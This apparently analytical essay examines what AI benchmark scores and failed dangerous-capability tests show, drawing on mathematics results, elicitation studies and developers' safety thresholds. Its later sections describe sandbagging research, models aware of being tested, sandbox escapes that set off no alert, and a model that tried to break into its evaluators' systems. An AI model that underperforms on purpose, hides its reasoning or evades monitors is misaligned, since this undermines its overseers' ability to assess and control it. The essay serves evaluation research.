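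Mitchell's main example of good controls is a long dispute about babies. In 2007 researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that had helped another one up a hill to a puppet that had pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. In their experiments, babies preferred the pusher when only the pushing scene had a bounce, and chose each puppet about equally often when both scenes had one. The original study's first author disputed this, and in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Mitchell thinks that AI research needs more exchanges like this, and that its conferences discourage them by treating replication as unoriginal.

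*Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, says that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. If that is right, even a sound test of one mathematical skill gives little evidence about a model's other mathematical skills.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go much further and hold that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. But they concede that flawed benchmarks don't prove this. They write that SWE-bench Verified may have overstated what models can do, but that this doesn't show the capability is absent.

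### Scores that rise together and problems without answers

Models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, which we would not expect if each benchmark measured only its own quirks. Without that correlation, it would make little sense to combine many benchmarks into a single scale, as the research organisation Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index.

A correlation between models' scores on different benchmarks is weaker evidence for a general ability than it looks. Any two things that grow over time will be correlated, as height and vocabulary are in children. Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an intelligence-test item that correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren. Release date plays a similar role for models, because newer ones have had more training of every kind, including practice for benchmarks.

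Comparing models of about the same age is more informative. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives overall index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but scored 164 to Fable's 167 on the software version. The two models are close overall, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that skills in AI don't predict each other. But their order changes with the subject, so a mathematics score is a poor basis for choosing a programming model.

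Models' solutions to previously unsolved problems are a stronger reply to the sceptics. By the end of 2025, models were solving extremely hard problems with known answers, and Epoch AI predicted on its *FrontierMath* page for open problems that they would soon solve some that no human had. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists a disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, and results on ten more problems in August. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs came later in the year. If the high scores had come only from stored answers and superficial tricks, we would have had no reason to expect these results.

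Fodor suspected that reasoning models were matching and mimicking steps from their training data. Landgrebe and Smith predict that models won't cope with token sequences absent from that data. The proofs count heavily against both ideas, at least in mathematics. A model may still have recombined known techniques, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out solutions to open problems often do, but human mathematicians solve many of these problems the same way. Fodor also concluded that a benchmark score alone doesn't establish general reasoning ability, and the proofs don't contradict this because they aren't benchmark scores.

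Someone also has to check that a problem described as open is actually unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found published solutions unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", but he called the August 2026 results "big news".

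You can't tell from announced solutions how often a model succeeds, either. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI disclosed more on 6 October 2026, when it released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given.

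### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of original problems by expert mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can run Python code and submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. The grader checks the answer but not the reasoning.

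When FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, solving 40 of the 41 private problems. By then AI models had solved every problem at least once, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. But even if the best model of July 2025 had unfairly lost a mark on each of those 19, restoring the marks would leave its score below 50%, so these errors can't explain most of the rise.

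Memorization is a more serious worry, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* report on an earlier round of testing explains that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five that OpenAI had never seen. Access therefore doesn't seem to have helped, though eight is a small sample.

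The argument is stronger for GPT-6 Astra. If Epoch AI still holds back the same problems, at least 13 of them remained after the June removals. Astra missed only one private problem, so it solved at least 12 that OpenAI could not have trained it on.

Fodor had a different doubt about FrontierMath. A problem that demands deep insight from people may not demand it from a model, which might guess the final answer by some clever rule of thumb. Scores on the tier can't settle this because the reasoning isn't graded, but tests that require a whole proof can. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems research problems whose solutions its contributors have found but not published. First Proof (2026) reports that in October 2026 thirty experts judged GPT-6 Astra to have solved seven out of ten correctly, which it could not have done by guessing final answers.

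So GPT-6 Astra very probably earned its Tier 4 score by doing mathematics, but that doesn't show that the tier is representative of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom tested the same model on 68 of Erdős's conjectures that were still open in August 2026, which Bloom chose as the most interesting and difficult. The model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with one attempt and a budget of $300. It resolved two, or 3%, and four other models resolved none.

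Both 97.6% and 3% fairly describe how well GPT-6 Astra does mathematics. The lower figure may understate its ability, because a model can find a valid argument and then run out of money while proving standard results that are missing from the Lean library. AI can also do more than that figure suggests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page counts 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release that month.

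On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to this way of measuring progress. In their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving them only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They say that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

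For most of history, a mathematician who solved a famous problem nearly always understood something new and could explain it to others, so solutions were a good sign of understanding. A system that produces a correct proof nobody can follow breaks that connection. This objection is about construct validity, and better grading can't answer it. It affects the claim that models advance mathematics as much as the number of theorems suggests, but not the claim that they can prove hard theorems.

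### Scores and useful work

First Proof comes closer than most tests to measuring what the medallists care about, because its experts also judge how well each solution is explained and whether it credits earlier work. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil, a scaffold that runs on the same model, got nine problems right and cited adequately in seven. The experts still found the writing generally weak, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average marks. Many of the correct proofs would have needed more work before they could be published.

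The gap in programming is similar. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests.

A high score can also have less practical value if it is expensive to achieve. Running ProofCouncil on the ten problems cost $1,888, while running GPT-6 Astra alone cost $36, so two more correct answers cost over $1,800.

A low score can accompany very useful work. A model that fully solves 6% of 4,000 open problems has produced more than 200 new results, while one that gets 97.6% on problems with known answers has added nothing to mathematics. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost of each new result at $100 to $1,000. How much a success rate is worth depends on things the score doesn't measure, including the value of a success, the consequences of a failure and how easily someone can tell them apart.

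### From "passed these items" to "has the ability"

A developer can make several kinds of claim on the strength of a test, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The model passed these items | A sound grader, and a description of the model, its tools and its budget |
| It can do this at all | One success that memory, luck and human help don't explain |
| It would pass about this share of similar items | A fair sample of items, and a margin of error |
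| It passed by using the ability | Hidden or altered items, cues removed, and a look at the working |
| It has the ability | Success on different kinds of test for the same ability, with a stated range and reliability |
| It will be useful for this job | A trial on the job, judged by people who do it |

Even the most modest claim can mislead if it omits the test conditions. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning benchmark. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, which is the same for every developer's model. Both scores are correct, but they are for different systems.

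One real success is enough to support the claim that a model can do something at all, however many failures preceded it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) page calls results such as the one on the unit distance problem an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research. Such a result leaves the model's success rate unknown.

A claim about a success rate needs a margin of error as well as the rate. If the Tier 4 problems were a random sample of similar problems, 40 out of 41 would be compatible with a true rate from about 87% to nearly 100%. Under the same assumption, First Proof's seven out of ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 90%.

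Claiming that a model has an ability means predicting how it will do on problems nobody has tried it on, so tests that resemble each other add little support. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra's mathematical ability is good because it is varied: numerical answers to hidden problems, written proofs marked by experts, and formal proofs of previously open conjectures. A shortcut that worked for one of these would be unlikely to work for all three.

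Cronbach and Meehl advised testers to state how valid a test was, as definitely as they could, rather than simply declare it valid. The same advice applies to claims about models. A mathematician who reads that "GPT-6 Astra is good at mathematics" still has to guess what the model can do. A more useful claim is that the model can often prove, within a day and without help, research results whose known proofs are at most 12 pages long, that it rarely settles the hardest of Erdős's open problems for $300, and that someone should check its citations.

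## What a failed dangerous-capability test shows

Some tests look for abilities that developers hope a model lacks, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. A null result, in which the model doesn't show the ability, is reassuring, and a developer may release the model with fewer safeguards because of it. It therefore matters whether the model failed because it lacks the ability or for some other reason.

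A developer who writes a clumsy prompt for an ordinary benchmark gets a lower score and has a reason to fix the prompt. On a test for dangerous abilities, a low score is the result the developer was hoping for, so there is less reason to fix it. Careful testers therefore work on elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do through better prompts and tools, extra training or more attempts.

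### Weak tools and too few attempts

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic claims about what models can do, describes two findings about elicitation. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, observed in 2024 that models that fail without tools or a scaffold often succeed with them. METR found that on certain agent tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. If testers report that a model can't do something but don't report how they tried to elicit it, readers learn only that the model failed in one test configuration.

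Testers can also miss an ability by stopping after one or two attempts. In May 2026 AISI ran a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Shah (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The model completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. If its true success rate on the harder range was 30%, testers would have had a 70% chance of missing the ability with one attempt and about a one-in-three chance with three.

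### Refusals and filters

A model that refuses a task hasn't attempted it. Harding and Sharadin define an ability by what a model reliably does when it tries, so on their view a refusal is no evidence about whether the model has the ability.

AISI tested whether models can get out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on the tests by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), says that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, even with its safeguards switched off. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts it did make succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If the refusal rate was the same in that sandbox, counting refusals as failures would have lowered the 45% to about 16% and made the new model look little better than the earlier ones.

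Some refusals come from a filter added by the company serving the model, not from the model itself. *FUSE* (2026) tested 12 models on dangerous chemistry and biology and found that the companies serving them silently filtered between 0% and 78.6% of responses, depending on the model. A developer can improve a safety score by adding such a filter without making the model less capable. The filter may be enough protection against ordinary users, but someone who stole the model could run it without the filter.

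### Agents that give up

An agent may also stop working before its time runs out. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, studied this with ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. For each task, the grader can confirm up to 16 capabilities, the highest of which is running any code the attacker likes. The researchers gave two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, up to 2,000 turns (model responses) per run.

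On their own, the agents rarely used that allowance. DeepSeek stopped early in 96.7% of its runs and MiMo in 92.7%. When the researchers told the agents to continue after each stop, the average number of confirmed capabilities rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo.

The researchers also looked at 21 tasks where Claude Mythos Preview had reached the highest level. Over three runs per task, MiMo covered 32.4% of the capabilities when it could stop at any time and 53.3% when it had to continue. It covered 67.0% when the researchers also changed how the agent summarised its progress.

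In some runs, an agent's summary listed a capability as impossible to achieve. DeepSeek later achieved the capability in 10.6% of these cases and MiMo in 13.7%, so a tester who accepted these judgments as final would have been wrong more than a tenth of the time. The judgments were still somewhat informative, because runs on the same tasks without them achieved the capability about twice as often (21.8% for DeepSeek and 28.7% for MiMo).

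Giving an agent more turns eventually adds little. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. A tester who reports a flat curve like this gives a much better reason for stopping than the agent's opinion that the task is hopeless.

### Holding back on purpose

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a way to detect this from neuropsychologists, who use it on people who may be faking symptoms. Someone who knows none of the answers to 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right by guessing, and will get 10 or fewer only about once in 7,000 tests. A score of 10 therefore suggests that the person recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

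This method catches only clumsy sandbagging. When the researchers told small language models to underperform, the models tended to favour one answer position instead of avoiding the right answer. A model that always picks option B scores about 25% on four-option questions, the same as a model that knows nothing.

More capable models may be harder to catch underperforming on purpose. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which models took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, then retook it with instructions to reach a particular lower score. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also more prone to underperform on request. The experiment shows that models can hold back when told to, but not that they do so unprompted.

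*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect models that deliberately underperform. One team trained five models. Two of them did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing the password.

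After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal states, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. It had missed a sandbagger and accused all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, which was still worse than chance.

Removing the sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, which made it a poor way to detect sandbagging, but this doesn't matter to a tester who only wants to know what a model can do. Training on examples from other tests did not work, so the tester needs at least one correct solution to the dangerous task itself. Taylor and colleagues also caution that full performance may be harder to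 elicit from models that underperform because of their own goals than from models locked with a password.

### Knowing that it is a test

A model can hold back selectively only if it can tell when someone is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model chooses to behave, for example whether it sabotages its user's work. If the model suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would behave when it thought nobody was watching.

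Suspecting a test doesn't give a model a skill it lacks, so a genuine pass on a test of ability counts as much as it would without the suspicion. A failure becomes less informative only if the suspicion makes the model refuse or hold back. Suspicion may instead make the model try harder, as students usually do when they know an exam counts.

The 96% also measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it acted differently as a result. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure closer to the latter. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, investigators using interpretability tools found evidence that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed,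 or in which direction.

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its performance, a tester could run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the scores. The tester could also read the model's written reasoning, but this check is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The hardest problems any earlier model had solved this way would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down might also deliberately underperform without showing it in its written reasoning.

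Apollo Research (2026) argues that models' awareness of being tested undermines the evidence from evaluations, and that this damage becomes harder to detect as models improve. That is a good reason to trust null results less, but not to conclude that a model that failed has a hidden ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that gaps in evaluation generally create uncertainty and do not prove that a dangerous capability exists.

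### What a run of failures rules out

As in the formula for pass@*k*, a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent trial has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of failing all *n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, which medical statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, and 100 failures with a rate of up to 3%. To rule out a rate of 1%, a tester needs 299 failures, since 0.99^299 is 0.0495 and 0.99^298 is just over 0.05. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 failures.

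These bounds are less reassuring if an attacker can try many times. If the true success rate were at the upper bound, *n* attempts would, by definition, all fail only 5% of the time, so an attacker who made as many attempts as the tester would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Trials are often not independent either. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that test makers write many prompts as variations on a few templates, so a model that fails one will tend to fail the others. The usual correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 299 prompts count as about 157 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. If an expert tries a hundred prompts and bases each on the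 reply to the last, the whole sequence counts as one trial.

The bound also applies only to the procedure the tester used. When Kang and colleagues let their agents stop as they liked, neither model reached the highest level in any of its 63 runs on the 21 tasks. If those runs were independent, the upper bound on each model's success rate under that procedure would be 4.6%. When the researchers used their best method to make the same models keep going, DeepSeek reached the highest level on two of the 21 tasks and MiMo on five.

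### Whether a capable model would have passed

A null result is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if a model with the ability would probably have succeeded at least once. Kaur expresses this as a likelihood ratio. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one trial succeeds if the model is dangerous, and *q*₀ the chance if it is not. After *n* failures,

likelihood ratio = [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

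The new odds that the model is dangerous are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the failures are no evidence, and a ratio near 0 means they are strong evidence of safety.

The table shows the formula's results when the examiner initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, and when a model without the ability would never succeed (*q*₀ = 0).

| Chance that a capable model succeeds on one trial | Failed trials | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model has the ability |
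|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 30% | 1 | 0.70 | 41% |
| 30% | 10 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.90 | 47% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 299 | 0.74 | 43% |

One failure under a very good procedure is stronger evidence than 299 failures under a very poor one. Kaur gives a similar example with success rates of 90% for a dangerous model and 10% for a safe one. By the formula, a single failed trial then divides the odds of danger by nine. If a fixed list of prompts elicits harm from a dangerous model 0.1% of the time and from a safe one 0.05% of the time, the same formula gives about 4,400 failures to reduce the odds by that much.

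Another of Kaur's results is correct but easy to misread. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, with harm rates of 1% for the dangerous model and 0.5% for the safe one, and says that seeing no harmful outputs carries 1.4 times as much evidence as seeing exactly one. Both results favour the safe model, although the comparison sounds as if they point in opposite directions. The dangerous model would produce about five harmful outputs on average and the safe one between two and three, so seeing only one favours the safe model by about 7 to 1, and seeing none favours it by about 14 to 1. Kaur acknowledges in the body of the paper that a single harmful output favours the safe model here, but the abstract describes a result with no harmful outputs as "outweighing" a failure.

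### Positive controls

Testers can use the formula only if they can estimate *q*₁, and a model that fails every trial provides no estimate. Kaur proposes using a positive control, a model that testers already know has the ability. They put it through exactly the same procedure and count its successes. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate, without which nobody can weigh the null result.

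Suppose the control passes 8 out of 10 trials and the new model fails all 10. The control's true success rate could be as low as about 44%, but a model with even that rate would fail ten times in a row only about 0.3% of the time. If the control also fails all 10, the new model's failures are hardly evidence that it lacks the capability. The test itself may be broken, like the hacking task that AISI accidentally made impossible. A control would have exposed that mistake, because a model known to be good at hacking would have failed too.

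A control model's success helps interpret another model's failure only to the extent that the two models are similar. Claude Mythos Preview was in effect a control for Kang and colleagues. Its successes proved that the 21 tasks were possible and that the grader worked, but not that the usual procedure suited DeepSeek or MiMo, which stopped too soon. Taylor and colleagues had a better control because they could supply the password and see the same model do well on the same test, but nobody has such a password for a model whose abilities are unknown.

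One can allow for this by including *d*, the chance that a capable model would hold back or give up throughout the test for some reason that doesn't affect the control:

P(all trials fail | capable) = *d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*₁)^*n*

If *d* is 20%, the likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.2 however many trials the tester runs, and an examiner who started at 50% can't get below about 17%. Kaur makes the related point that if a model follows a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, extra trials can't reveal more than that strategy allows. The tester can make progress only by reducing *d*, for instance by training the model on a correct solution or making it continue after it stops.

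### One success against many failures

A single genuine success can establish that a model has an ability. Kaur calculates that if a procedure wrongly reports success 1% of the time, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 100.

Kaur contrasts this with a null result, which Kaur says leaves the odds that a model is capable under *some* procedure almost unchanged, whatever the number of trials. That claim is too general. It holds if a capable model would almost never succeed under the tester's procedure, but if such a model would succeed 1% of the time, then by Kaur's own formula 299 failures divide the odds by 20.

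A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability when the tester has tried harder and more skillfully to elicit it, but it can't rule out success by a method nobody has tried. The procedure that finally took DeepSeek and MiMo to the highest level on a few of the 21 tasks cost an average of only $2.82 and $14.56 a run, respectively.

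## Which successes should count towards a danger threshold

Many developers set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for added safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind. A model can appear to reach a threshold in the same ways that it can inflate an ordinary score, such as by remembering the answers, fooling the grader or succeeding once in a hundred attempts. An examiner marking an arithmetic test would refuse credit for all of these, but someone deciding whether a model could help a terrorist should be slower to dismiss them.

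### The thresholds developers use now

The three best-known policies define their thresholds largely by what people could do with the model. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its High threshold at models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its threshold at "uplift", or extra help from the model, that goes to people with low to medium resources and adds to the expected harm on a severe scale.

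OpenAI and Anthropic also have a higher threshold for new kinds of weapon. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's covers a model that could replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help someone commit mass murder, so developers rely on substitutes. OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, an internal advisory group can ask for deeper checks, such as laboratory studies or having experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. Anthropic no longer fixes its tests in advance, because preset tests may miss new risks or raise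 an alarm too early. Instead, its staff set out their reasoning in a risk report every three to six months.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Automated tests with preset warning scores, then deeper checks if needed | Early-warning tests, expert assessments and other information | An argued case, with no fixed tests |
| Consequence | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A response plan, and a reasoned safety case before outside release | Its own planned protections, and stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry |
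| Elicitation | A version that hardly ever refuses, with the best available scaffold | Scaffolds and computing power suited to the threat | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk |

OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Google DeepMind makes a similar allowance because outsiders may try much harder than its own testers to elicit a capability. However, in a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

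None of these definitions of biological risk gives a success rate, so a reader can't tell whether a model that enables one novice in 200 to succeed would count.

Such gaps matter more now that laws refer to these policies. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Providers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document relating its practices to both sets of rules.

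Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that adopted all of the group's best practices would have scored 54%. Every developer scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

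These scores rate written commitments, not what the companies do, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since rewritten their policies. But the criticism about accepted risk still applies to the definitions above. Unless a developer states what probability of harm is too high, it has no principled way to decide how often a model must succeed before the success matters.

### Dangerous facts and remembered answers

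Suppose a novice's experiment fails and a model explains why. The novice gets the same advice whether the model reasoned from the symptoms or repeated a passage from an old laboratory manual. OpenAI's tests include questions about solving laboratory problems, and a model that answers them from memory should therefore get full credit towards the danger threshold, even though its answers are not achievements of biological reasoning.

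A correct answer shouldn't count towards a danger threshold if the model remembers only which option is correct, because that can't help anyone cause harm. To check for this, testers should remove the options and ask the question as a confused beginner would.

A model may help a novice even when it has only memorised what someone had already written down. The novice could have found the same material with a search engine, but would have had to know what to look for and which of several conflicting sources to trust. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 takes account of what novices could already find, since those tools included search engines. Evaluators still need to measure how much the model adds, without assuming that it adds a lot or nothing.

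A remembered answer can be strong evidence that a model meets a threshold for existing weapons, but almost no evidence that it meets one for new weapons. There is no manual for something nobody has made, so a model that replaces a leading specialist has to handle problems it hasn't seen. Testers should therefore insist on fresh problems for the new-weapons thresholds, as they should for claims about mathematical ability.

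### One success in a hundred

A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts would score very low on most benchmarks. Whether it is dangerous depends on how much an attacker loses from the other 99 attempts, and on whether the attacker can recognise the one that worked.

Suppose an attacker wants a program that exploits a known software flaw, and can test each attempt on a private copy of the software and see at once whether it works. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, the attacker needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. At $15 per attempt, roughly what Kang and colleagues paid per run for one of their agents, this would cost about $4,500. The model should count as able to help the attacker, despite its low success rate on single attempts.

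Whether a test would reveal such a model depends on how the tester counts attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), AISI reports average success on single attempts at its hacking puzzles, while OpenAI gives its models 16 attempts at each of its simulated networks and counts any success. Even with 16 attempts, a model with a 1% success rate would have only about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once.

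Now suppose that each attempt takes a team three months in a laboratory and costs $50,000. At the same 1% success rate, the team would need 100 attempts on average, which would take 25 years and $5 million. The team might also have no safe way to find out which attempt had worked. A rare success under these conditions adds little to the danger, though a rise from 1% to 30% would add a great deal.

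A failed attempt can also end the whole effort, for instance by leading to an arrest. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* the chance that it fails in a way that rules out any more. If the attacker otherwise keeps trying,

P(eventual success) = *p* / (*p* + *c*)

With *p* at 1% and no risk of being stopped, success is certain in the end. If *c* is also 1%, the chance of success falls to 50%, and if *c* is 20%, it falls to about 5%. If every failure is final, the chance is 1%.

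This difference affects how to read tests on simulated networks. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. Nobody was defending the network, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting each step right on the first try. It will nearly always finish if it can repeat failed steps, but only 19% of the time if its first mistake gets it caught.

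AISI rightly concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but that the test couldn't establish how it would do against good defences. That is still a serious finding, because being caught at one company doesn't necessarily stop an attacker from trying others. An attacker with a 5% chance of success against each of 1,000 small companies could expect to break into about 50 of them.

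### Passes that tell nothing about harm

Some passes should not count towards a danger threshold. If the right option in a multiple-choice test on dangerous biology is usually the longest, a model that picks the longest option may score 90% and have nothing useful to tell a novice. A pass on a hacking test should not count either if the model succeeded because someone left the secret string in an open folder, since real targets rarely leave the answer exposed.

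Even so, a developer shouldn't dismiss a suspicious pass before someone has read the transcript. OpenAI's automated tests are supposed to prompt a closer look. A false pass does harm if the developer treats the score as final, but little if the closer look exposes it.

The cheating can also be dangerous in itself, as with the model that tried to break into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt was poor evidence of whether the model could do the task it had been set, but it is relevant to a separate Anthropic threshold. That threshold covers AI systems that have extensive access and some capacity for subterfuge, and could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences.

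### What a user could bring about

A better standard for these thresholds is what a particular kind of user could bring about with the model that they could not bring about without it. In its simplest form,

uplift = P(harm | user has the model) − P(harm | user does not)

Both this standard and the idea of achievement depend on what causes a success. An examiner wants to know whether the model succeeded because of the ability the test was meant to measure, while someone guarding against misuse wants to know whether the model's help would cause the user to succeed. For guarding against misuse, how the model produced that help matters only as evidence of whether it would help again.

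The standard gives credit that an examiner would withhold. CyberGym, one of the tests Epoch AI describes, gives a model a description of an old software flaw and asks for code that makes the program crash. The crash counts only if it no longer happens once someone has repaired that flaw. This is a sensible rule for testing whether the model can exploit the flaw described. But Anthropic found that leading models cause a crash more than 95% of the time if any flaw will do, and a real attacker would be happy with any flaw. (Crashing a program is still a long way from controlling it.)

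The standard for counting towards a danger threshold is also stricter than the standard for achievement, because a model can do something difficult through real skill and still add little to what a user can accomplish. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, each of which tests a skill in isolation. But to carry out an attack, a user needs those skills to work one after another, on a network that somebody may be monitoring.

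Whether a success counts depends heavily on what "without the model" means. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. If developers compared each new model with the best existing one, their models might never reach a threshold. If ten models in a row each raised an attacker's chances by a tenth, few people would call any one increase significant, but together they would multiply those chances by 2.6. Both companies do consider rivals' models when they decide how strong their safeguards must be. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could let standards weaken across the industry.

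Some existing thresholds fit the standard badly. OpenAI's High threshold for hacking requires a model to automate attacks or to automate finding and exploiting flaws. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that models may make human hackers far more effective before the models automate anything. If a model made every competent criminal ten times as productive, the attacks would harm victims just as much even though people were still carrying them out.

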